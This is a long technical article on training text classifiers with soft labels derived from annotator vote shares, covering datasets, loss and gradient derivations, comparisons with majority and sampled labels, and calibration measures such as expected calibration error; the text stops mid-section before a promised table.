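# Fine-tuning transformer classifiers on soft labels from annotator disagreement

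## Annotator votes, majority labels and fine-tuned classifiers

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "hateful", "offensive" or "normal". A classifier learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. Because one person's label is unreliable, dataset builders usually ask several annotators to label each text, and the annotators often disagree. Dataset builders usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which gives each text a single class, called a hard label, as its training target. A soft label instead records the share of annotators who chose each class, and a classifier can train on those shares directly. Which target is better depends on what the disagreement consists of and how the classifier's probabilities will be used.

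### From five votes to a training target

In natural language inference (NLI), an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One item in SNLI, a standard NLI collection, describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and pairs this with the statement "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Of five annotators, three chose entailment and two chose neutral. With the classes in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction, the two targets are:

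- hard label: (1, 0, 0)
- soft label: (3/5, 2/5, 0/5) = (0.6, 0.4, 0)

The hard label would have been the same if all five had chosen entailment, so it can hide a lot of disagreement. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) study Insta-CTSR, a collection of Instagram comments that five annotators each graded for the severity of cyberbullying. All five gave the same grade to only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the study set, and 28.6% split three to two. The majority label also drops the second most common grade. A comment that three people call mild and two call moderate gets the same target as one that three call mild and two call severe, although a moderator would probably want to treat them differently.

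Items with no winning label tend to be left out of the data. Bisharat and colleagues excluded 1,757 of 11,310 cyberbullying comments from their study set because no severity level led the vote. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) excluded 919 of 20,148 social media posts because each post's three annotators had picked three different classes.

A soft label loses information too. It does not record who cast which vote, and five votes are a small sample of the annotator distribution, the probabilities with which the whole pool of annotators would choose each class. Two items with identical soft labels can therefore have very different annotator distributions. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new votes on the parachute item, 50 for entailment and 50 for neutral. Another item, about whether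 a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music, had the same original split of three for entailment and two for neutral, but 93 of its 100 new votes were for neutral.

### Encoder, logits and fine-tuning

Most classifiers in this literature are pretrained transformer encoders, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. An encoder splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers with information from the other tokens. Pretraining sets the network's weights (its millions of adjustable numbers) through exercises such as filling in missing words in large amounts of unlabelled text.

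A classification head sits on top of the encoder. It is a small layer that takes the encoder's representation of the text and produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of (2.0, 1.6, −1.0) give probabilities of about (0.58, 0.39, 0.03), close to the original parachute vote. Logits of (5, 1, −1) give about (0.98, 0.02, 0.00). Both outputs pick entailment, so they would score the same on accuracy. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter. A gap of about 0.41 splits the probability between two classes 60 to 40, and no finite gap produces exactly 1 and 0.

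Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on labelled examples. The network processes the examples in small batches. For each batch, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the targets, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. One full pass through the training examples is an epoch. Researchers hold back a validation set, which they use to compare saved copies of the model (checkpoints) and choose settings, and a test set for the final measurement.

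Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, fine-tunes DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 NLI items for five epochs. Kohli uses another 467 items for validation and 467 for testing, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. At 16 items per batch, training takes about 137 updates per epoch and fewer than 700 in all. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on three larger collections with ordinary labels, so the soft labels adjust a classifier that is already competent at NLI.

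Other studies differ in design, which affects how far their results generalize. Bisharat and colleagues use the same encoder with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each of ten parts of the data serves once as the test set. They keep all comments on one Instagram post in the same part. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) freezes the pretrained network and trains only a small head on its output. This isolates the effect of the target but doesn't show what happens when the encoder's weights are also trained.

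### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. When choosing a training target, it helps to divide the causes slightly differently, into mistakes, unclear instructions, ambiguous text and differences of judgement.

Mistakes include misreadings, slips and hasty clicking for pay. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators answer inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks, though not every inconsistency is an error, since a person torn between two readings may honestly give each in turn. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) provides more direct evidence from the HateXplain posts. Two specialists reviewed 597 test posts on which a classifier had contradicted the majority label, and judged the label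 problematic in 335 of them. Some were plain errors, such as derogatory posts about an identity group with the label "normal". Others lay on the border between offensive and hateful, where "error" may be too strong a word. Because the reviewers looked only at posts where the classifier disagreed with the label, the count is weak evidence of the error rate in the whole collection.

Annotators who agree about what a text means may still label it differently if the instructions are unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of "Berlin decided ...", where annotators could label "Berlin" as a location or an organization unless the guidelines say how to label a city that stands for a government. The same paper uses a reclaimed slur as an example of text that lacks the information needed to label it, because whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it. *Data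 Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates these two problems because they have different remedies. Better instructions would resolve the disagreement about "Berlin" but not the one about the slur.

Annotators still disagree when the instructions are clear and everyone reads the text carefully. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) found that Black participants rated the same online comments as more offensive than other racial groups did, and that people over 60 rated them as more offensive than middle-aged people did. Shared training does not remove such differences. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) employed eight gender studies students and refined the guidelines with them over three rounds, but the students still disagreed about whether "wtf", typed at a chatbot, is abuse.

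### When the votes are a sensible target

Training on vote shares makes sense only if new annotators from the same pool would produce roughly the same shares, and if the shares describe something the classifier's users want to know. Differences of judgement can meet both conditions. If 40% of readers find a comment abusive, that share describes how readers received it, at least in the pool that voted. Ambiguous text usually meets both conditions too, provided the classifier will have no more context than the annotators had. A divided output is then reasonable, although a 40% share measures how many readers guessed that the author meant harm, not the probability that the author did.

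Disagreement caused by unclear instructions meets only the condition of reproducibility. Another group would also split over "Berlin", but the split reflects a gap in the guidelines that one more sentence could close. Careless votes are worse. Suppose one vote in ten is a random click among three classes. A text that every attentive reader labels entailment then has an expected soft label of about (0.93, 0.03, 0.03). The random clicks add the same noise to every other text on which attentive readers agree, so the noise carries no information about the text.

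Careless votes are hard to remove cleanly. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) points out that genuine annotators can look like spammers, for instance by failing an attention check for innocent reasons, and that filtering can distort the label distribution. *NUTMEG* (2025), a statistical model for separating spam from real disagreement between groups, underestimates disagreement in simulations where it is very common and overestimates it where it is very rare. Vote counts alone also don't show why annotators chose their labels, so a three-to-two split looks the same whether it comes from error or real disagreement. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a slower method in *VariErr NLI* that collects these reasons. They define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, so they had annotators explain their labels on 500 NLI items and then judge whether each explanation was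 valid.

### The case for one true label

The older view is that each item has one true label and that disagreement is noise around it. Its classic form is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the hidden labels and each annotator's error rates together. On this view a soft target can still make sense, but it means something else. Take two classes, equally likely beforehand, and five annotators who are each right 80% of the time, independently. After a three-to-two vote, the probability that the majority is right is

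0.8³ × 0.2² / (0.8³ × 0.2² + 0.2³ × 0.8²) = 0.8

The appropriate target is therefore (0.8, 0.2) rather than (0.6, 0.4). The two views differ more as the number of votes grows. If 50 annotators split 30 to 20, the noise model gives the majority class a probability close to 1, while the soft label stays at (0.6, 0.4).

For tasks with a checkable answer, the noise model is often right. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for disagreement that comes from human or methodological error, and recommends fixing the mistakes or the task. Pei and Jurgens also tested reading comprehension and found that better-educated participants scored higher. A systematic difference between groups can therefore be a difference in skill, and it would be odd to train a question-answering system to reproduce it.

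The noise model has more trouble explaining disagreement in NLI. Nie and colleagues screened their annotators with control items on which people almost all agree, and individual accuracy on those items settled at around 92%. Carelessness at that rate cannot turn a clear item into a 50–50 split. They also collected another 100 votes on samples of the items from a separate group of annotators. The two groups' distributions differed by a KL divergence (a measure of distance between distributions, zero when they match) of about 0.04, whereas a uniform guess over the three classes scored 0.55 on the SNLI items and 0.36 on those from a second collection, MNLI. The split is therefore a stable property of the item and the annotator pool. A defender of the noise model can reply that some items are so hard that people guess, and later versions of the model do include item difficulty. But a classifier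 can still usefully predict the distribution of those guesses if they divide the same way every time.

Singh and colleagues go further and call the annotator distribution "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it", provided that annotators "legitimately disagree". Their claim depends mostly on this condition, which is plausible for politeness and for much of NLI. A dataset does not meet the condition merely by having several votes per item.

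### From aggregation to shared tasks

Crowdsourcing made it cheap to buy many labels from non-experts online, which at first increased the need for aggregation methods like Dawid and Skene's. By 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty were arguing that disagreement between annotators carries useful information. In an influential test on images, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 51 human judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs and trained eight kinds of image classifier on the resulting distributions. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the images least like the training data.

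The results on text were less uniform. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, compared training methods across language and image datasets and found that soft labels beat aggregated labels where each item had many votes from good annotators. On other datasets, a mix of soft and adjudicated labels generally did best when models were scored on agreement with the adjudicated label. That same year, a team including several of the same researchers ran the first Learning with Disagreements competition, which gave researchers common data and scoring. According to Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the 2021 competition used six corpora, including images, the 2023 edition covered only subjective text tasks such as hate speech and misogyny, and the 2025 edition had separate tracks for predicting the distribution of labels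 and for predicting individual annotators' labels.

### The datasets

Eight collections supply much of the evidence on soft labels.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 3,113 sentence pairs | 100 |
| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot's last reply is unsafe | 990 conversations | 60–70 |
| POPQUORN | Politeness, from 1 to 5 | 3,718 emails | 6.7 on average |
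| Insta-CTSR | Severity of cyberbullying | 9,553 comments in the study set | 5 |
| EPIC | Whether a reply is ironic | 3,000 post–reply pairs | 5 (median) |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse towards chatbots, on five levels | 6,837 user turns | at least 3 |
| HateXplain | Hateful, offensive or normal | 20,148 posts | 3 |
| CIFAR-10H | Which of ten objects an image shows | 10,000 images | about 51 |

For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so it is much more contested than ordinary NLI data. The count above excludes a further part of ChaosNLI, on a two-way task. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited raters in the United States and India to judge conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The provocations do not always work. In one item, reproduced in *SimBench* (2025),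 the chatbot's reply is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." POPQUORN, from Pei and Jurgens, also has offensiveness ratings for 1,500 comments, with an average of 8.7 votes each.

Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) drew the irony corpus in *EPIC* from Twitter and Reddit. According to *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025), the corpus had 74 annotators from five English-speaking countries. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports some disagreement among annotators on 66% of the items.

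The 4.1% unanimity figure for Insta-CTSR applies to comments that at least three of five annotators rated above "not cyberbullying". Bisharat and colleagues exclude the remaining "not cyberbullying" votes when they compute the severity distribution, so some of the dataset's soft labels are based on only three or four votes.

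## How the training loss changes when the target is a distribution

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, accepts vote shares without any new formula. For one item with target p = (p₁, …, p_K) and model probabilities q = (q₁, …, q_K), the loss is

L = −(p₁ log q₁ + … + p_K log q_K)

where log is the natural logarithm. With a hard label, only one term survives: minus the log of the probability that the model gives the majority class. Under a soft label, every class with a vote contributes in proportion to its share. On the parachute item, which three annotators labelled entailment and two neutral, the hard-label loss is −log q₁ and the soft-label loss is −0.6 log q₁ − 0.4 log q₂.

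The soft-label loss is also the average of the ordinary losses for the five votes, three of which are −log q₁ and two −log q₂. Training on the soft label is therefore equivalent to training on each vote separately with a weight of one fifth.

### Target entropy and KL divergence

The loss splits into two parts:

L = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus H(p), the entropy of the target, which measures how divided the votes are and does not depend on the model. The two losses therefore have the same gradients and the same minimum, at q = p.

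The parachute item has an entropy of 0.673, so even a perfect classifier has a soft-label loss of 0.673 on it. A hard label has zero entropy, so its loss can fall towards zero. A soft-label training curve that sits above a hard-label one therefore doesn't indicate a worse fit. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) reports both cross-entropy and KL divergence to the annotators' votes for five ways of training an image classifier. In all five, cross-entropy is higher by 0.154, the average entropy of the votes.

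KL divergence is not symmetric. The version inside cross-entropy, KL(p‖q), is forward KL, and it weights each class by its vote share. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), weights each class by the model's own probability. With a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) they compare as follows:

| Model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.96 | 0.42 |
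| (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.51 |

Reverse KL is zero at this target and 0.51 at (1, 0, 0). Singh and colleagues prefer forward KL because they mistakenly place the minimum of reverse KL at (1, 0, 0). *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) gives the standard result that both directions have the same minimum when the model can output any distribution, and can have different ones when it cannot. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, add that the two have the same gradients, to first order, near the optimum. The two directions behave differently when the model starts far from the target or lacks the capacity to match it. Forward KL then tends to spread probability over every class that has votes, while reverse KL tends to concentrate it on the most likely classes.

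Some of the preference therefore remains, since a badly overconfident prediction has less than half the loss under reverse KL that it has under forward KL, as the third row shows. Forward KL is also more practical, because reverse KL is infinite whenever the model assigns any probability to a class with no votes, and softmax assigns some to every class. On the parachute item, where nobody chose contradiction, reverse KL would be infinite whatever the model predicted, unless someone first replaced the zero in the target.

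### The gradient on the logits

Training adjusts weights by following the gradient of the loss, and the first step is its gradient on the logits. From the softmax formula, raising logit zₖ changes log qₖ at a rate of 1 − qₖ and changes the log probability of every other class at a rate of −qₖ. Multiplying each rate by minus the target share and adding up (the shares sum to 1) leaves

∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

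The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so a negative value raises the logit and a positive value lowers it. The annotators' votes affect the update only through these K differences, one per class. The gradient for each weight in the head or the encoder is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the corresponding logit. Those multipliers depend only on the text and the current weights.

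Here are the two losses on the parachute item, and their gradients with respect to the entailment logit, as the model's probability for entailment rises. All the remaining probability goes to neutral.

| Probability of entailment | Hard-label loss | Hard-label gradient | Soft-label loss | Soft-label gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.50 | 0.693 | −0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | −0.40 | 0.673 | 0 |
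| 0.80 | 0.223 | −0.20 | 0.778 | +0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | −0.10 | 0.984 | +0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.01 | 1.848 | +0.39 |

When the model predicts 0.9, the hard label gives a gradient of −0.1, which raises the prediction, while the soft label of 0.6 gives a gradient of 0.3, which lowers it. The hard-label gradient approaches zero only as the predicted probability approaches 1, which requires an increasingly large gap between the logits: about 2.2 for a probability of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. The soft-label gradient reaches zero at a probability of 0.6, where the gap is only 0.41.

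Soft labels limit the gaps between logits only among classes that share the votes. A unanimous item has the same target under soft and hard labels, so its logits drift apart in both cases. On the parachute item, the contradiction class received no votes, so the gradient on its logit is q₃ − 0, which is positive at any finite logit and keeps pushing the logit down.

Zucchet and Linderman derive a consequence for the classifier as a whole. Suppose training has reached a point where no small change to the weights of the final layer lowers the average loss. Multiplying all the logits by a number slightly above 1 is one such change, so it cannot help either, which means that (q₁ − p₁)z₁ + … + (q_K − p_K)z_K averages to zero over the training items. Since log qₖ equals zₖ minus a constant that is the same for every class, it follows that

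average entropy of the predictions = average training loss

Zucchet and Linderman confirm this numerically in language models, which are classifiers over the next token. Combined with the split above, this result implies that a soft-label classifier ends up at least as uncertain as the votes, on average over its training items. A hard-label classifier's uncertainty instead falls to zero along with its loss. Both statements concern averages, so a classifier could still be uncertain about the wrong items. A short fine-tuning run may also stop well before the equality holds.

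### What majority voting estimates

A model trained on hard labels often can't predict a probability near 1 for every text's majority label, even though the gradient on each text always pushes towards 1. The model has to give similar texts similar outputs, and their majority labels may differ. Suppose it cannot tell apart a large group of texts, each with a 60–40 annotator distribution over two classes. If five people vote on each text, the binomial formula gives the 60% class a majority on about 68% of the texts. The hard-label gradients then balance when the model predicts 0.68 for that class.

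The model has therefore learned the probability that a label wins a five-person vote. This probability changes with the size of the panel. It is 0.65 with three annotators, 0.85 with 25, and about 0.98 with 101, although the average vote share is 0.6 in every case. Collecting more votes and then training on the majority label thus moves the model further from the annotator distribution.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a version of this for two classes, with annotators who vote independently according to the same linear rule. A logistic regression fitted to all the votes recovers the vote probabilities. One fitted to majority labels finds the right boundary between the classes, but its weights are too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. When the model has the correct form, using all the votes also locates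 the boundary more precisely than using majority labels.

The same theory contains the best argument for majority labels. If the model has the wrong form, for instance because annotators follow different response curves, the boundary it learns from the full votes soon stops improving as votes per item increase, while the boundary it learns from majority labels keeps improving slowly. Cheng and colleagues therefore see practical value in cleaned labels when the uncertainty can't be modelled correctly. This is probably less of a problem for a fine-tuned transformer, which is far more flexible than logistic regression, but the theory doesn't settle that. The argument also concerns only which class the model ranks first, so it gives no reason to read a majority-trained model's predicted probability of 0.68 as a vote share.

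### One random vote per item

Now replace the majority label with a single vote, drawn at random from the five. On the parachute item the target is entailment with probability 0.6 and neutral with probability 0.4, so the expected loss is

0.6 × (−log q₁) + 0.4 × (−log q₂)

which is the soft-label loss exactly. The gradients agree on average too. At a prediction of 0.9, an entailment vote gives −0.1 on the entailment logit and a neutral vote gives +0.9. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to +0.3, the soft-label value.

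The price is noise. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that the expected squared length of the sampled gradient exceeds that of the soft-label gradient by

1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²)

A three-to-two split adds noise of 0.48, a four-to-one split 0.32 and a unanimous item none, so only contested items add noise. The noise persists even when the model's prediction matches the soft label. At a prediction of 0.6, the soft label gives the entailment logit a gradient of zero, while a single vote gives −0.4 or +0.6.

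Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, compare single labels with class probabilities as targets for stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of the batch-by-batch updates used in fine-tuning. They assume a reasonably well-behaved loss and a model expressive enough to represent the true class probabilities. Under these assumptions, single labels and true probabilities lead to the same best model. With single labels, however, the weights only reach a neighbourhood of that optimum, whose size grows with the learning rate and the gradient noise. With exact probabilities, the gradient noise at the optimum is zero and the weights converge fully. In a synthetic experiment, they found that both kinds of target reduced the loss at the same speed, but the single-label runs kept fluctuating slightly above the minimum. Runs with noisy probability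 estimates, such as a handful of votes would provide, also kept fluctuating, by an amount that depended on the noise.

Majority voting changes the quantity that the model estimates, and adding more majority-voted data doesn't correct this. Training on a single random vote per item keeps the quantity the same but makes the estimate noisier, which more items or a smaller learning rate can remedy. A dataset with one randomly assigned annotator per text therefore still trains a model towards the annotator distribution, even though the labels show no disagreement.

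In experiments, training on soft labels and training on individual votes mostly give similar results. Peterson and colleagues took image classifiers already trained on ordinary labels and fine-tuned them on human votes, either as soft labels or as randomly drawn hard labels. Cross-entropy against the human votes was 0.28 for both methods on one network, 0.34 for soft labels and 0.35 for hard labels on a second, and 0.32 and 0.31 on a third. For text, *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets, using two pretrained language models. Two of the simplest methods did best in most cases. One uses soft labels, and the other turns every vote into a separate training example. Their losses are almost the same, but the second method gives a text with ten votes twice the weight of one with five. It also takes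 longer per epoch. Both methods beat more elaborate losses, including ones that Kurniawan and colleagues built directly from their evaluation metrics.

### Votes delivered as hard labels

The most detailed test of the equivalence is Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's study, published in May 2026. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, from scratch for 200 epochs on 80% of the CIFAR-10H photographs, so the study involves no text and no pretrained model.

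Two main methods fed the votes to the network as hard labels. Stochastic label sampling draws a new label for every image at the start of each epoch, according to the vote shares. Multipass shuffles each image's actual votes once, then uses one per epoch, repeating the list when it runs out. A second run of multipass with another shuffle tested whether the order matters. A further control reassigned the vote distributions at random among the images and sampled labels from those.

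With all the votes available, the results on held-out images were:

| Training target | Cross-entropy against the votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% |
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| Stochastic label sampling | 0.505 | 87.0% |
| Multipass | 0.494 | 87.1% |
| Sampling from shuffled distributions | 2.297 | 12.0% |

The first three rows average ten runs and the last two average five. Sampling and soft labels were statistically indistinguishable, and the gap between them was much smaller than the variation between runs. Multipass was also statistically indistinguishable from sampling, and the order of the votes made no material difference.

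Shuffling the distributions across images left the model with a loss of almost exactly log 10, or 2.303, the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh conclude that the match between each image and its own votes is essential. That is true, but the control doesn't isolate the effect of annotator disagreement, because shuffling also gives most images the wrong majority class, and no classifier could learn from that. A better control would keep each image's majority class and shuffle only the distribution of the remaining votes.

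The study's new finding concerns small numbers of votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the full distribution, trained on those, and measured cross-entropy against the full distribution:

| Training target | 5 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| Stochastic label sampling | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
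| Multipass | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |
| Multipass, other order | 0.556 | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.523 |

Hard labels did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons, and in nine of them they did better in all five runs. The statistical evidence is still weak. With five paired runs, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 0.031, so no single comparison could be significant after correction for 12 comparisons, however consistent the results. The comparisons are also not independent, because the three hard-label methods in each column are compared with the same soft-label runs. Finally, the soft-label loss rose from 0.539 at 25 votes to 0.563 at 50, which is hard to explain except as chance, and that increase is about as large as many of the differences in the table.

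If the advantage is real, it must come from the path of training, since the expected loss is the same. One plausible explanation is that a network trained for 200 epochs can precisely fit the sampling error in a soft label from five votes, which is harder when the label keeps changing. Consistent with this, hard labels helped slightly more on images whose few votes misrepresented the full distribution, but the correlations were only about 0.05 to 0.16. Hard labels also led to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The largest curvature was 105 under sampling and 242 under soft labels. Multipass was just as flat, at 104, even though it draws no new labels during training, so randomness alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

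Cross-entropy rose the longer Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each sampled vote as the label. It was 0.503 when they redrew the labels every epoch, 0.546 when they kept each draw for 5 epochs, 0.605 for 10 and 0.669 for 50. All four schedules have the same expected loss, so equivalence in expectation does not guarantee equal results. The expectation averages over possible draws, but a network trains on the labels it actually gets, and 50 epochs are long enough for it to start memorizing them.

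Kohli's NLI run fine-tuned a transformer for only five epochs, so sampling one label per item in each epoch would have given five draws per item. If an item's annotators split three to two, there is an 8% chance that all five draws are the majority label, and the model is then never trained on the minority label for that item. A soft label gives the exact vote shares every time the item appears, with no extra computation. Soft labels therefore seem the safer default for short runs, though a comparison on text with five votes per item could show otherwise.

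### Soft labels as an auxiliary task

In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, an early study on text, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) used soft labels as the whole training target, as Peterson and colleagues had done for images. On part-of-speech tagging of tweets, with about five votes per word, training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised accuracy against expert labels from 77.9% to 80.0% and lowered cross-entropy against the votes from 2.58 to 1.67. Training on the expert labels gave much higher accuracy, 89.2%, but the worst cross-entropy, 3.34.

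A year later, Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues (2021), a group that included several of the same researchers, took a more cautious approach in *Beyond Black & White*. They kept an ordinary hard-label classifier and added a second output that predicted the soft label. The two outputs shared most of the network, and training minimized the sum of their losses. They used the second output only to help the first and measured accuracy on the main task, partly because the field had no accepted way to score a predicted distribution.

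Fornaciari and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they added a second output that predicts the distribution of annotators' votes. It rose from 85.7% to as much as 86.8% on part-of-speech tagging, and from 73.6% to as much as 77.1% on judging whether a stem belongs to a word. The gains persisted when majority votes replaced the expert labels in the main task, so they did not come merely from giving the network a second source of information. The researchers tried three losses for the second output: cross-entropy, forward KL and reverse KL. Under two of them, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell on the stem task. Reverse KL did best in most conditions, but not significantly so. To keep it finite, they converted the votes with a softmax, which leaves no class at zero. Their networks were recurrent and convolutional, designs that predate fine-tuned transformers.

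The gradient at the main output is still the prediction minus the hard label, so the output's confidence still rises towards 1, and the votes influence it only through the layers that the two outputs share. Adding both losses on a single output would instead be the same as training on the average of the two targets, which for the parachute item is (0.8, 0.2, 0). With separate outputs, only the second estimates the annotator distribution, and anyone who wants that distribution could train on soft labels alone. Kurniawan and colleagues included a multitask combination of soft and majority labels among their 14 methods, and the two simple methods still performed best in most cases.

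## Measuring calibration when annotators disagree

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the corresponding labels occur. If it gives its top class a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 texts, that class should be correct on about 90 of them. Researchers have usually counted a class as correct if it matches the majority label, which makes the standard measure of calibration favour overconfident models on texts where annotators disagree.

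### Voted-label ECE

The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. With majority labels as the reference it becomes voted-label ECE, which takes four steps to calculate:

1. For each item, find the class with the highest predicted probability. That probability is the model's confidence.
2. Sort the items into bins by confidence, for instance 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1.
3. In each bin, compare the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of items whose majority label matches the model's top class.
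4. Average the gaps over all bins, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its number of items.

In symbols, with n_b of the n items in bin b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

By voted-label ECE, a model that ignores annotator disagreement can be far better calibrated than one that reproduces it. Suppose annotators split 62/25/13 on every item in a test set, with the same class always getting the most votes. Kohli gives this as a typical split in ChaosNLI. A model that outputs (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) for every item has a confidence of 0.62, and its top class always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 and its voted-label ECE is 0.38. A model that outputs (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) also has an accuracy of 1, but its voted-label ECE is only 0.01.

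In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue against measuring calibration on voted labels when annotators disagree. They reason that a classifier that predicts the annotator distribution on every item should count as perfectly calibrated. An oracle that outputs each item's exact vote shares meets this requirement, but its voted-label ECE is poor. Its accuracy is 1 by construction, and its confidence is below 1 wherever anyone dissents. Accuracy is therefore never below confidence in any bin, so the choice of bins doesn't affect the result, and the ECE equals 1 minus the average majority share. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle's ECE is 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

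The classwise variant of ECE bins the predictions for each class separately instead of using only the top class. The oracle does worse than RoBERTa on that too (16% against 10%), so the problem is the reference label. A larger test set doesn't help either. In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) simulated a two-class task with known probabilities and turned them into hard labels with a threshold. A model that output the exact probabilities had an ECE of 0.1151 with both 500 and 10,000 items.

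### Drawing the reference label from the votes

True-label ECE follows the same four steps but uses a label drawn at random from the item's votes instead of the majority label. The name is a little misleading, since a randomly drawn vote is no truer than any other. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws 100 sets of labels, calculates ECE for each with 15 bins, and averages the results. In the 62/25/13 example, the drawn label matches the top class 62% of the time. The exact model's true-label ECE is therefore 0, apart from sampling noise, and the overconfident model's is 0.37.

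Improving calibration against voted labels can worsen it against true labels. Tao and colleagues trained a small network on points from three clusters, one of which had votes split 70 to 30. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's logits by a single number, and fitted that number to the majority labels. Voted-label ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while true-label ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

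Sampling noise biases ECE upward. Within a single draw, the share of matching labels in a bin differs from the expected share by chance, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. Averaging over 100 draws makes the result more stable but does not remove this bias. With 1,560 test items (about half of ChaosNLI) spread evenly over the ten bins that a three-class model's confidence can fall into, a perfect model would have an expected true-label ECE of about 0.027. Differences between models below roughly 0.03 therefore mean little.

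Leznik's measure avoids this noise by comparing the average prediction in each bin with the average vote share instead of drawing labels. A model that outputs the exact vote shares scores zero at any sample size. Leznik defines the measure for two classes, but using vote shares in place of drawn labels also works for the top class when there are more than two. Leznik also argues that ECE favours overconfident models even when the labels are random draws. But this argument relies on comparing each prediction with a single drawn label, whereas ECE compares bin averages, in which most of the randomness cancels.

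True-label ECE still ignores every class except the top one. A model that outputs (0.62, 0.13, 0.25) swaps the two minority classes but also scores 0. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) rejects ECE for this reason and uses KL divergence instead. Kohli's per-class distributional ECE also addresses the problem. For each class, it bins the items by their predicted probability for that class and compares the average prediction in each bin with the average vote share. It then averages the results over the classes, which gives the model above a score of 0.08.

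### Scores for the whole distribution

Three measures compare the full prediction q with the full vote shares p on each item and then average over the test set. The Brier score adds up the squared differences:

Brier score = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)²

The other two are the log score, which is the soft-label cross-entropy calculated on test items, and KL divergence. They always rank models in the same order, but only KL divergence is zero for a perfect model. Here are four models on the 62/25/13 items:

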